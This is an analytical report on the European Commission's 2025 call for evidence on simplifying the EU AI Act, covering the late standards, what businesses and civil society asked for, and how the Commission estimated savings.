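# The European Commission's 2025 call for evidence on simplifying the AI Act

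## What did the Commission ask, and why in 2025?

From 16 September to 14 October 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ran a call for evidence on simplifying the EU's digital rules. In a call for evidence, the Commission publishes a short description of something it plans to do, and anyone may comment in free text. This call concerned the Digital Omnibus, a planned set of amendments to many digital laws, including the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

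The Commission received 512 responses. On 19 November, five weeks after the call closed, it published two legislative proposals. One, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was a proposal to delay and amend parts of the AI Act. An amended version became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

The Commission called for evidence on simplifying the AI Act before most of the law's rules applied. The Act had entered into force on 1 August 2024.

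### The timetable and the missing standards

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, into four levels according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A few uses, such as social scoring, pose an unacceptable risk and are illegal. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet a list of requirements. Systems with a transparency risk, such as chatbots, have disclosure duties, and the rest pose minimal risk. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises those models.

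Most of the argument in 2025 concerned the high-risk level, which has two groups. Annex III systems are used for listed purposes, such as hiring. Annex I systems are in products that EU product law already covers, such as medical devices. According to SWD(2025) 836, the European Commission staff working document that accompanied the November proposals, a provider of either kind must manage the data properly, keep documentation and records, inform users, make human oversight possible, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements.

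These duties were to apply in stages. The dates below come from the staff working document and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic* (2024).

| Date in the 2024 text | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses; the AI literacy duty (Article 4), under which organisations must ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently |
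| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including those for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for Annex I systems |

By September 2025 the first two dates had passed. The third was less than eleven months away.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. They include accuracy and robustness, for example, but a company still has to work out how accurate its system must be, which test to use, and what paperwork will prove it. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written for this purpose, are supposed to supply those answers. A company doesn't have to follow them, but if it does, its system is presumed to comply, and in certain cases the company may assess the system itself instead of paying an outside assessor. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck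 and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, and called harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". The European Commission has described them on its website as "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty".

CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, missed the deadline of 31 August 2025 for writing the standards. The Commission had asked them to write the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. It updated the request to match the final text only in June 2025, at most three months before the deadline.

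The European Commission reported that many national governments had also missed their deadline. Member states are responsible for most enforcement of the Act on AI systems, and they had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which authorities they had chosen and what penalties they had set. A missing authority can delay a company well before any inspection would have taken place. Some high-risk systems need an assessment by an outside body, which a national authority must first designate. If that authority does not yet exist, the company must wait or pay extra to use an assessor in another member state.

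In August 2025, two of the measures supporting the high-risk rules fell behind schedule within a month of each other, but the legal date for those rules did not change. The call opened sixteen days after the standards deadline.

### The pressure for a pause

The AI Act needed attention in 2025 because standards were late. The Commission dealt with it in the same exercise as cookie banners and reports of data breaches because of a wider campaign to cut regulation.

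In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on the EU's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Draghi criticised the complexity of EU technology rules and the overlaps between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU to address ‘consent fatigue’ and AI Act ‘challenges’*. The Commission then set two targets in its Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy: companies overall should face at least a quarter less administrative burden, and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) at least 35% less. The Commission's press release announcing the call, *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), presented the initiative as a contribution to those targets. Because the targets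 cover administrative burden in general, they don't determine which AI Act rules should change or whether a delay would count as a saving.

Meanwhile, some governments and companies wanted a pause. In June 2025 the Polish government suggested that the EU might "stop the clock" on digital laws it had already adopted, including enforcement of the AI Act. The EU had just postponed companies' sustainability duties in the same way. That summer 50 European business leaders, including senior people from Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips, asked in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop" before the Act's key obligations began. They wanted time for companies to prepare and for the rules to be simplified further, which is a larger request than waiting for standards. Other open letters in the same months argued against any pause.

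Draghi joined the first camp the week the call opened. At a conference marking a year since the report, he said that the high-risk stage should wait "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to Pinsent Masons. The business leaders had complained of unclear and overlapping rules, while Draghi questioned whether the rules would do more harm than good. A postponement was under public discussion in September 2025. Agence Europe reported in *European Commission launches work on its future 'omnibus' legislation* that the Commission might reopen both the AI Act and the GDPR for targeted amendments.

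### The text of the call

The call for evidence, Ares(2025)7724296, is four pages long. Its Dutch version is titled *Digitale omnibus (digitaal pakket voor vereenvoudiging)*. In the call, the European Commission announced that proposals would follow in the last quarter of 2025, but warned that everything in the document, including the timing, could change. It expected to propose one directive and one regulation, but later proposed two regulations.

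Five areas were in scope:

- rules on sharing and reusing data, found in the Open Data Directive, the Data Governance Act and a regulation on moving non-personal data freely within the EU;
- rules on cookies and other tracking technologies in the ePrivacy Directive;
- duties to report cybersecurity incidents;
- the "smooth application" of the AI Act, in the English wording that Privacy World's *EU seeks feedback on proposed digital package to simplify and modernise regulations* (2025) reproduces;
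- electronic identification and trust services.

Apart from that item in the list, the Commission described the content of its AI Act plans in only two places. In the first, a two-sentence paragraph, it said it aimed to ensure "the optimal application of the recently adopted rules" and give legal predictability to businesses about to apply them. It would try to "address implementation challenges identified in consultation with stakeholders and member states", while considering the needs of small mid-caps (companies somewhat larger than SMEs) and helping the Act fit together with other laws.

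The second place is a line in the list of objectives, where the Commission promised a "predictable and effective application" of the AI Act, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission launches major effort to simplify EU digital rules*. The Commission added that this application should be aligned with the availability of all the necessary support and enforcement structures.

This gave respondents very little to comment on, because the Commission cited no article of the Act, no particular duty and no date. It did not mention the AI literacy duty or the powers of the AI Office, though it would propose changes to both two months later. It was more specific about cookies, where companies would have to ask for consent less often and users would get central tools for managing their choices, and about incident reporting, where it described a streamlined process for notifying the authorities. For the AI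 Act, it described a problem in general terms and did not specify a remedy. The summary on its consultation portal, under the heading *Digital package*, is no more specific, though the phrase "targeted adjustments" there shows that the Commission meant to amend the law and not just issue guidance.

The call did not explicitly mention a delay. The closest it came was the line about support and enforcement structures, which could mean either that the Commission would speed up work on the standards and authorities so that they were ready for August 2026, or that it would delay the rules until they were ready. The grammar favours the second reading, since in that line the application of the Act has to align with the structures. In November the Commission did propose linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. In light of that proposal, the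 line looks like a fairly clear hint of a delay. In September, only people who already knew about the clock-stop campaign would have noticed the hint, and they were far more likely to work for a trade association than to be ordinary citizens.

The Commission invited all interested parties to respond, naming businesses, civil society, experts and public authorities. They could comment on its analysis of the problem and on possible solutions, and send expertise and factual material. The Commission set no questions and did not ask for compliance costs in a common format. It also invited ideas for further simplification in the coming years. These would feed into the Digital Fitness Check, a separate and slower exercise in which it planned to examine how the EU's digital laws work together.

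The Commission told people who had already responded to one of its earlier consultations on these subjects that they need not send their views again. Some organisations with strong opinions on the AI Act may therefore not have responded to this call, so the 512 responses from the autumn are not a full record of who had asked the Commission for what.

The Commission predicted a considerable cumulative cut in regulatory burden. It gave examples for data intermediation services, incident reporting and cookies, but none for AI. It expected no negative consequences for fundamental rights or the environment. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, singled out that statement as alarming in its response.

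The Commission also said it would not carry out an impact assessment, the report in which it normally compares policy options and their effects before proposing a law. It reasoned that there were few options to compare because the amendments were technical and would lower the cost of compliance without changing the spirit of the laws. Instead, it promised the staff working document, which would include the evidence it had gathered, the results of the consultations and an analysis of the savings.

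This reasoning suits a shared form for reporting incidents, but it suits a postponement of the high-risk rules much less well. A postponement involves several choices, including how long it lasts, which systems it covers, and whether the rules start on a fixed date or when the standards become available. Because the Commission had not mentioned a delay, it did not have to explain in the call why it didn't need to compare those options.

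### The set questions came earlier

The Commission also runs public consultations, which are open to everyone, like calls for evidence, but use a questionnaire with set questions. Because respondents answer the same questions, officials can calculate what share of them chose each answer. In a call for evidence, respondents choose what to write about, so officials have to read and interpret each submission. Respondents who do not mention an issue may be indifferent to it, may agree, or may have run out of time.

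The Commission asked set questions about the AI Act in a consultation on the Apply AI Strategy, its plan to get more European companies and public bodies to use AI. The consultation was open from 9 April to 4 June 2025, and the Commission ran a call for evidence alongside it. Two similar exercises in the same months dealt with the revision of the Cybersecurity Act and the European Data Union Strategy. The Apply AI questionnaire also covered subjects including access to data, AI in sectors such as energy and healthcare, and skills, according to the EDIH Network, a network of EU-backed centres that help organisations adopt digital technology.

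When it launched the questionnaire, the European Commission said that it would ask about two things: the challenges of implementing the Act, and how the Commission and the member states could give better support. The staff working document shows how it went about the first. The European Commission asked companies that develop AI what the main obstacle to implementing the Act was, and it asked organisations that use AI about their most significant challenge. The answers on offer to both groups included these two, which turned out to be the most popular:

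- "lack of available standards, guidance documents, or other tools to support compliance";
- "uncertainty about the scope and which rules will apply".

It also asked which aspects of implementation had caused particular difficulty so far. Another part of the questionnaire covered barriers to AI in general. The answers the Commission counted there included difficulty finding out which rules apply, uncertainty about future legislation, and the burden of adapting internal procedures.

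The first of the two quoted answers combines standards, which CEN and CENELEC write, with guidance, which the Commission can write itself and much faster. A company that chose this answer might have been waiting for a technical standard on data quality, which would give it a reason to want the August 2026 date moved. Or it might have wanted a ten-page explanation of whether its product was high-risk at all, and could be content with that. In the questions it later reported, the Commission did not ask whether the date should move.

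## What did businesses, civil society and others ask for?

Companies and business associations sent almost two-thirds of the 512 responses. The Commission published this breakdown:

| Respondents | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Business associations | 35.9% |
| Companies | 27.2% |
| Citizens | 9.8% |
| NGOs | 9.4% |
| Academia and research | 3.9% |
| Public authorities | 3.5% |
| Trade unions | 2.2% |
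| Consumer groups | 1.6% |
| Others | 6.6% |

About 320 responses came from business and just under 70 from NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations together. Two-thirds of the companies were SMEs. Just over a quarter of all responses came from Belgium, where many lobby groups have their EU offices, and 4.7% came from the United States.

Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages reflect the views of those who follow Commission consultations and have time to answer them. They do not show what share of European companies wanted a delay. One association may speak for thousands of firms, and a large company can respond both directly and through its associations. The responses are better evidence of which changes organised groups wanted by October 2025, and why.

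Respondents could write about other topics, such as cookies, without mentioning AI, so the total number of responses does not show how many addressed the AI Act. In its staff working document, the Commission called the AI feedback "substantial" and reported that a "broad majority of business stakeholders" wanted new dates for the high-risk rules. It did not say how many responses discussed AI or how many took each position, so the number of businesses behind that majority is unknown.

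### Three ways to move the dates

The timing of the high-risk rules was the most debated AI topic. The businesses that wanted a change, large ones especially, disagreed about what kind. The Commission sorted their requests into three groups:

- a grace period, generally of one year, in which companies would comply voluntarily and face no penalties;
- a full postponement until the harmonised standards had been adopted and published, with suggestions ranging from 6 to 24 months;
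- sectoral rules or guidance, in some cases with different starting dates for different sectors, which companies in medical devices, machinery, construction, railways and cars particularly favoured.

In its *Digital Omnibus Call for Evidence*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asked for at least 24 more months for both Annex III and Annex I systems, with fines delayed by the same amount. It based this partly on internal estimates from the committee drafting the standards that the full set might not be available before the end of 2026. It also cited the study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, according to which companies often need more than 12 months to comply with a single standard and the high-risk rules may involve up to 35 standards.

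A company that started work at the end of 2026 would therefore need until at least the end of 2027. The 24-month delay Bitkom requested would move the Annex III date to August 2028, which leaves a reasonable margin. But it would also move the Annex I date from August 2027 to August 2029, more than two and a half years after Bitkom expected the standards. The calculation supports the Annex III request much better than the Annex I request.

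Some groups representing small firms also complained about the timetable. ACT | The App Association's *Consultation on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), written on behalf of small app developers, asks for a two-year pause. The European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups and SMEs, thought the standards were unlikely to be fully available in time (EAIF, 2025). According to the Commission's summary, however, many SMEs asked for guidance, support tools, simplified compliance and subsidised conformity assessments, "rather than legal changes necessarily". Both accounts can be true, since a firm that mainly wants help paying an assessor may belong to an association that wants a pause.

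Meta, which develops general-purpose AI models, went furthest in its *Call for Evidence* (2025), asking the Commission to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act "so that it may be reformed".

Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed delaying the Act, as did some citizens and some standardisation bodies. The standardisation bodies' opposition is a little surprising, because late standards were the main argument for delay. The Commission did not name these bodies. Many of the NGOs had held this position for months. On 9 July, 43 associations wrote to three commissioners asking them not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

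### Products with their own safety laws

Manufacturers' second complaint concerned the two sections of Annex I, and a later application date would not fix it. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as machinery and medical devices, on top of existing product law. For products in Section B, such as cars, the EU instead works the requirements into each sector's own legislation.

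Bitkom wanted the Section B approach for every product in Annex I. It argued that manufacturers do not know how the new AI standards will fit with the standards they already follow, and that the bodies that assess medical devices are already under strain without having to check AI. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package*, which the technology trade association published in June 2025, before the call opened, also begins with a proposal to move AI requirements into sectoral laws. In *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, German industry asked the Commission to exclude Annex I altogether.

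Bitkom wanted the car industry removed even from Section B. It said EU vehicle approval rules and United Nations technical regulations already covered "all relevant aspects" of high-risk AI in driving.

The German consumer federation vzbv took the opposite view in *Digital Omnibus* (2025), arguing that the Act complements sector rules and that excluding Annex I would expose consumers to AI risks those rules do not sufficiently address. Comparing the AI Act with each product law, requirement by requirement, could settle the factual part of this dispute, but neither Bitkom nor vzbv did so in its argument.

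### What should count as high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk category, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. Several respondents wanted to widen or protect this exemption.

One of them submitted an unsigned paper, *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025). The German parliament's lobby register, Lobbyregister (2025), lists the paper in an entry on EU digital law, and a later version of the entry, Lobbyregister's *Plädoyer für die Vereinfachung bestehender Digitalgesetze auf europäischer Ebene* (2026), gives Google Germany as the organisation behind it. Google wanted the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to establish three points:

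- A provider's documented self-assessment, made in good faith, should normally be enough to claim an exemption.
- A system should be high-risk only if its provider "positively states" that it is meant for a high-risk use. A general advertising tool would not become high-risk because someone occasionally placed a job advertisement with it.
- The exemptions listed in the Act should be examples, so that other systems without significant risk could qualify too.

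Meta proposed amending the Act to narrow its rules on biometrics, so that a tool for identifying public figures in photographs would not count as high-risk. It also wanted the employment rules to exclude translation tools, scheduling assistants, grammar checkers for applicants, and basic matching or filtering tools that do not profile or evaluate people.

Few people would worry about exempting the grammar checker, but the filtering tools are a harder case. Liberties, a network of civil liberties organisations, warned in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) that wider exemptions could free ranking, recommendation and scoring tools from proper oversight. Such tools shape decisions indirectly, since a recruiter may make every final choice without seeing the applicants that the software filtered out. Meta's condition, that the tool must not evaluate anyone,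 would resolve this problem only if companies and authorities agreed on when filtering becomes evaluation.

vzbv rejected any narrowing of Annex III or Article 6. It also opposed lighter rules for SMEs and small mid-caps, on the ground that a company's size has no bearing on the harm its system can do.

### General-purpose models

According to the Commission, several large businesses and associations, especially non-European ones, wanted to change the threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) during training, and providers of models above it have extra duties.

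Google and Meta both thought the threshold was a poor measure but drew different conclusions. Google, in *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus*, said the threshold could catch models no longer at the cutting edge and miss capable models built more efficiently. It asked for a tenfold increase, to 10²⁶, and suggested exploring a separate process for finding models that match the performance of larger ones with less computing power.

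Meta asked the EU to delete Chapter V, which contains all the rules for general-purpose models. It argued that risk comes from how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses. It said a small model trained for influence operations may be more harmful than a huge one trained to translate text. Meta also argued that computing power is hard to measure, noting that the AI Office's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in providers' estimates.

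These are good reasons to distrust the threshold but weaker reasons to delete the chapter, because it also contains documentation duties for models below the threshold. Google made much the same criticism but asked for an additional way to identify powerful models.

Both companies also wanted the EU to limit the Act's copyright duties, so that developers would not have to apply EU copyright law to training done outside the EU. The Commission noted that publishers and media groups were wary of any weakening of the copyright rules.

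vzbv wanted to keep the duties for general-purpose models, including those for models with systemic risk, because it saw them as protecting consumers from discriminatory or inaccurate systems. It did not discuss the threshold. In WITNESS's *Submission to Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video cited the code of practice for these models as a sign that commitments from major developers matter.

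### Requests about single articles

Some respondents listed changes to particular duties. The table gives a selection.

| Article | What it does | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10(5) | Lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to correct bias, if strictly necessary | Bitkom: require only that the use is "necessary", and let providers keep the data for continued monitoring. Google: extend the permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models |
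| 27 | Requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights | Bitkom: accept a GDPR data protection assessment instead, and drop the duty to notify authorities. Liberties: keep both duties, and involve civil society in writing the template |
| 50 | Requires disclosure of deepfakes and certain other uses of AI | Google: start at least six months after the final code of practice. Liberties: no delay |
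| 57(7) | Gives companies written proof of tests in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial under official supervision | Bitkom: presume that a system that passes complies with the Act |
| 72(3) | Has the Commission set a template for monitoring systems after sale | Bitkom: delete |
| 82 | Lets national authorities demand further measures if a compliant system still poses a risk | Bitkom: delete |
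| 111(2) | Sets transitional rules for high-risk systems already on the market | Bitkom: waive development requirements for systems whose development began before August 2024 |

Bitkom accepted that the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 examines an AI system, while the data protection impact assessment examines the processing of personal data. But it complained that the two overlap in practice. Liberties thought the difference was large enough to justify doing both.

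Bitkom objected that Article 82 might lead 27 countries to each add their own demands. Deleting the article would be a bigger step than merging two forms, because it would remove authorities' power over systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

Respondents were similarly split on incident reporting. ACT | The App Association wanted one EU portal where a single report would satisfy the AI Act, the GDPR and other laws. Liberties wanted to keep the AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and thought providers should have to inform every relevant authority themselves.

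Other submissions were more general. BSA (2025), the software industry association, summarised its recommendations under headings such as consistency between laws and less duplication. WITNESS asked for more support and resources for supervisory authorities, and for disclosure rules that authorities can enforce.

### The argument over delay

Companies can comply with the high-risk rules without harmonised standards, but a company that designs its own accuracy tests in early 2026 may have to repeat the work if the standard later requires different tests.

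Google said in its cybersecurity comments that standards had also arrived late under the Radio Equipment Directive, an EU law on wireless devices, so manufacturers had to test their products against specifications they could only anticipate. It proposed that standards for such certification should always be published at least 12 months before enforcement begins, and that enforcement should be postponed if they are late. This is a strong argument for delay, partly because someone who fully supports the AI Act could accept it.

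EDRi answered that companies and public authorities need "clear, relevant and thorough guidance", and that changing the timetable would add to their uncertainty. But guidance would not give a company the presumption of compliance that comes with a standard, so it would address only part of the complaint.

EDRi also argued that because industry is over-represented in standard-setting, delays could become "self-fulfilling prophecies" for those who want a weaker Act. It cited ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, on the risk that late standards would be used to justify postponing the law. Liberties went further and called industry "mainly responsible" for the late standards. But the research it cited in that passage is about corporate influence over the process, not the cause of the delay, and the Commission had itself updated its request for the standards only in June 2025.

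If the law starts only when the standards are ready, anyone on the standards committee who prefers a later start has an incentive to slow the work, even if nobody has stalled on purpose. A fixed postponement, such as the 24 months Bitkom asked for, limits that incentive. Meta wanted the high-risk rules suspended until standards and guidance were "firmly in place", which would strengthen it.

Opponents of delay objected mainly that people would go without protection for longer. vzbv gave the most concrete account of how. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them, and Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of some of those decisions. People who do not know that a high-risk system was involved cannot ask for an explanation, and consumer organisations would find it harder to detect banned practices.

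Meta argued that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and product safety could deal with harm from AI. But vzbv noted that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. If a bank employee refuses a loan after looking at an AI system's credit score, the applicant may need Article 86 of the AI Act to get an explanation. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell a customer that it used such a system, although it needs to know whether the system is high-risk. The missing standards are therefore a much better reason to postpone the technical requirements than these rights.

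EDRi gave two examples from policing. Hungary had allowed real-time facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. The Act's restrictions on such uses had applied since February 2025, so this is an enforcement problem that keeping to the 2026 date would not solve. In Austria, police had used facial recognition on recordings of protests without an explicit legal basis. The Act's restrictions on that practice had yet to apply, so a delay would postpone them.

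EDRi also said that a delay could "punish" companies that had spent more than a year preparing. They would have paid for compliance while competitors that waited had not. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats the point on behalf of European consumer groups. EDRi named no such company, and most of the businesses that commented wanted new dates, though an association's position may not reflect the views of all its members. A prepared company would lose some of its head start if only the date moved, and might have done some of the work for nothing if the requirements changed as well.

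ACT | The App Association replied that a pause would strengthen the Act because companies could apply it properly and countries would apply it more consistently. That is plausible if the same rules start later. But the association also wanted to use the pause to look for "other possible paths for simplification", and Meta wanted to use it to remove an entire chapter. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) later urged legislators to postpone the high-risk rules quickly and then examine where the Act needed improvement. As the NGOs had feared, these groups wanted to use the extra time to change the law as well as to comply with it.

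## How strong was the Commission's other evidence?

The Commission also asked about the AI Act in four smaller exercises, and it took most of its figures from these rather than from the call. It reported the results in its staff working document.

| Exercise | Dates in 2025 | Who took part | Main complaint about the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply AI consultation, open to everyone | 9 April to 4 June | 230 respondents, including 90 companies and 41 business associations | Lack of standards, guidance or other tools (62 replies from AI developers) |
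| SME panel, an online questionnaire | 4 September to 16 October | 106 respondents, mostly small firms | Uncertainty about which rules apply (30%) |
| "Reality check", an online meeting | 16 September | Ten company participants and two civil society organisations | No count; costs, missing standards and overlapping laws came up |
| AI Pact survey, multiple choice | 16 to 30 September | 44 respondents | Ambiguous requirements and lack of guidance (75%) |

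The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme in which companies pledge to meet some of the Act's requirements before they have to. The Commission surveyed its signatories because most of the Act did not yet apply, so few other companies had any costs to report. This was sensible, but the respondents had volunteered for both the pact and the survey, and almost half had more than 750 employees.

### Missing tools or too little time

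In the Apply AI consultation, organisations that use AI gave much the same answers as developers. Of the organisations that use AI, 69 chose the lack of standards, guidance or other tools, and 57 chose uncertainty about which rules apply. The AI Pact survey listed guidance and standards as separate answers. In that survey, 75% of respondents cited ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, while 52.5% cited delays to the standards.

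Small firms seemed less concerned about standards. In the SME panel, 30% cited uncertainty about which rules apply, 18% access to standards, guidance or other tools, and 13% uncertainty about which authority would supervise them. When the Commission asked what would reduce their burden most, 33% chose templates and toolkits, 27% free advice from a contact point and 23% staff training. The answers it reported do not include a later start date.

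The panel represents small firms across the EU poorly, since 72% of respondents came from Greece, Poland and Spain. Its results are also hard to apply to the argument over dates, because the Commission did not report separately on firms that develop high-risk systems. Those firms need the standards far more than a shop that uses a chatbot does.

In the staff working document, the European Commission nevertheless described the high-risk timetable as the main concern of stakeholders, especially businesses. As evidence, it wrote that 77.5% of AI developers in the Apply AI consultation had named this as their main challenge. But the answer they chose was about missing tools, not the timetable, and it doesn't seem to have been the main challenge for all of them. The 62 developers who chose it are 77.5% of 80, and the 52 who chose uncertainty about the rules are 65% of the same 80. The two shares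 add up to more than 100%, so developers could apparently choose several answers.

The consultation is good evidence that developers lacked the tools they needed, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a delay. Twenty-seven companies in the consultation named uncertainty about future legislation as a barrier to AI, which gives some support to EDRi's argument that changing the timetable would make uncertainty worse.

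The Commission also wrote that the reality check "further confirmed" the earlier findings. It had advertised the meeting through the AI Pact and the Enterprise Europe Network, the business support network that ran the SME panel. The same company could have taken part in all four exercises and the call for evidence, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The €100,000 estimate

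At the reality check, the Commission asked companies what compliance was costing them. It wrote in its summary that some participants estimated at least €100,000 for each high-risk system. But the figure appears once in the list of quoted costs that follows, as a business association's estimate for each high-risk project.

This is ten times the figure in the impact assessment for the Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal. The Commission then estimated a maximum of around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases.

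The Commission did not explain what the association had counted. The 2021 figure seems to cover only the extra work for a company that already has good procedures, while the €100,000 may include the cost of setting them up. Missing standards are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even if they doubled the 2021 maximum, including verification, the cost would be €35,000.

Most of the other figures from the meeting concern staff. One company put the cost of AI literacy training at €100,000–150,000, and another had received quotes of €70,000–100,000. Three companies had 2, 10 and about 20 people working on compliance. The Commission did not name the companies or give their size, so outsiders cannot tell whether these figures are typical.

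The Commission's summary of the AI meeting does not record anyone challenging the €100,000 figure, though a challenge would have helped. At a similar meeting about cookies the day before, a business association said that a medium-sized publisher spends €100,000–500,000 a year on its cookie banner, and civil society participants replied that a standard banner costs almost nothing. The Commission did not use the €100,000 figure from the AI meeting in its savings estimates, which it based partly on the 2021 figures.

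### How the Commission estimated the savings

The European Commission estimated that its AI Act amendments would save a total of about €297–433 million a year, almost all of it from two measures.

| Measure | Estimated saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing companies' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | €1,000 for each company that uses AI |
| Moving the high-risk dates | €68–204 million | Costs are 34% higher without standards |
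| Moving some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | 55 EU staff replace 117 national staff |
| Extending SME reliefs to small mid-caps | €2.5 million | €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies |
| Ending the registration of systems exempted from the high-risk category | €148,500 | €100 for each of 1,485 companies |

The Commission started its estimate for the delay with the 2021 impact assessment. With standards available, providers of high-risk systems would together spend €100–500 million a year on compliance and about €100 million on verification, or €200–600 million in all. The Commission then used the AI Pact survey to estimate how much higher these costs would be without standards.

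The Commission published the survey answers and the resulting average of 34%, but not how it calculated that average. The last two columns below reconstruct the calculation from the published figures. They use the midpoint of each range, the lower limit of the open-ended range, and zero for respondents who gave no figure.

| Expected cost increase | Share of respondents | Increase used | Contribution to the average |
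|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 20% | 80% | 16.0 points |
| 50–80% | 13.33% | 65% | 8.7 points |
| 20–50% | 26.67% | 35% | 9.3 points |
| No figure given | 40% | 0% | 0 points |
| **Average** | | | **34.0%** |

Taking 34% of €200 million gives €68 million, and 34% of €600 million gives €204 million.

This method counts respondents who could not estimate the increase as expecting none. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to roughly €113–340 million. The Commission's figure is therefore more cautious, but the Commission did not explain its choice to include these respondents, which changes the result by two-thirds.

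Very few people supplied these percentages. Shares of 20%, 13.33% and 26.67% fit a group of 15 or 30 respondents, but no other group smaller than 45. The estimate for the whole EU therefore depends on nine people who gave a figure if there were 15 respondents, or 18 if there were 30. The respondents were also predicting the cost of rules that did not yet apply. The Commission itself wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of what it costs businesses to comply with the Act.

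Another problem is how long the saving would last. The Commission promised that the two Digital Omnibus proposals together would save businesses "at least" €5 billion by the end of 2029. That total equals the one-off savings plus three years of annual savings, counting the delay at its maximum of €204 million each year. The Commission's summary table more accurately gives the total as "up to" €5.05 billion.

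Under the proposal, all the high-risk rules would apply by August 2028 at the latest, so the delay would save money in 2029 only if companies that had complied without standards would still be paying more three years later. Some might be, if they had to redo their work, but the Commission gave no evidence that the full 34% would persist.

The estimate for AI literacy is larger and is supported by less evidence. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 13.5% of the 1.65 million EU enterprises with ten or more employees use AI. That makes 222,750 companies, and the Commission multiplied that number by an assumed €1,000 per company.

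In the AI Pact survey, 36% of respondents put their extra annual cost at €0–10,000, 17% at €10,000–50,000 and 8% at more than €100,000. The Commission reasonably thought the average company would pay much less, because large companies were over-represented and many firms train their staff anyway. But it had no data to support an average of €1,000 in particular. The saving would be about €45 million if the average were €200, and about €670 million if it were €3,000.

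One of the smaller estimates seems to contain a mistake. The Commission said there were 38,000 small mid-caps, 41% of large companies used AI, a third of those also developed it, and the Act's requirements affected a tenth of the developers. Multiplying these figures gives about 520 companies, but the Commission published 1,250, which is roughly the result if the 41% is left out. The error hardly affects the total, but a reviewer should have caught it.

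### The missing impact assessment

The public had four weeks to comment, and the Commission published its proposals 36 days after the call closed. Niestadt (2026) described the consultations as "quite brief" in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. In 2025 commissioners also held formal discussions with stakeholders on data policy, cybersecurity and the GDPR, but the Commission listed none on the AI Act.

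*AI Omnibus*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, criticises the Commission for inviting mainly the private sector to the reality checks and leaving out civil society. For the AI Act meeting, ECNL is right about the private sector but wrong about civil society, since two of the participants were civil society organisations. ECNL also objected that the Commission had not consulted the Advisory Forum, which the AI Act provides for, but the forum did not yet exist.

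Critics had a better case on the impact assessment. Niestadt explained that the Commission's own rules require one when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when the Commission has a choice between policy options. Under an agreement between the EU institutions, initiatives in the Commission's work programme should also generally have one, and the 2025 programme included the digital omnibus. Five days before the call opened, the Parliament had urged the Commission to prepare impact assessments for all its legislative proposals.

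As in the call, the Commission answered that the amendments were technical. In the staff working document, it added that they were targeted and would preserve the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. It also reported that respondents from all groups had asked for a targeted approach to the AI Act, not an overhaul.

The word "technical" fits some of the amendments, such as new codes for classifying the bodies that assess AI systems, but not a delay of up to 16 months. According to Niestadt, BEUC thought the two proposals went far beyond targeted changes.

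Lack of time would have been a better defence for not doing a full assessment, which might have left legislators unable to change the August 2026 date in time. Even so, the Commission could have used the staff working document to compare the kinds of delay that businesses had suggested. Instead, it compared its plan only with no postponement.

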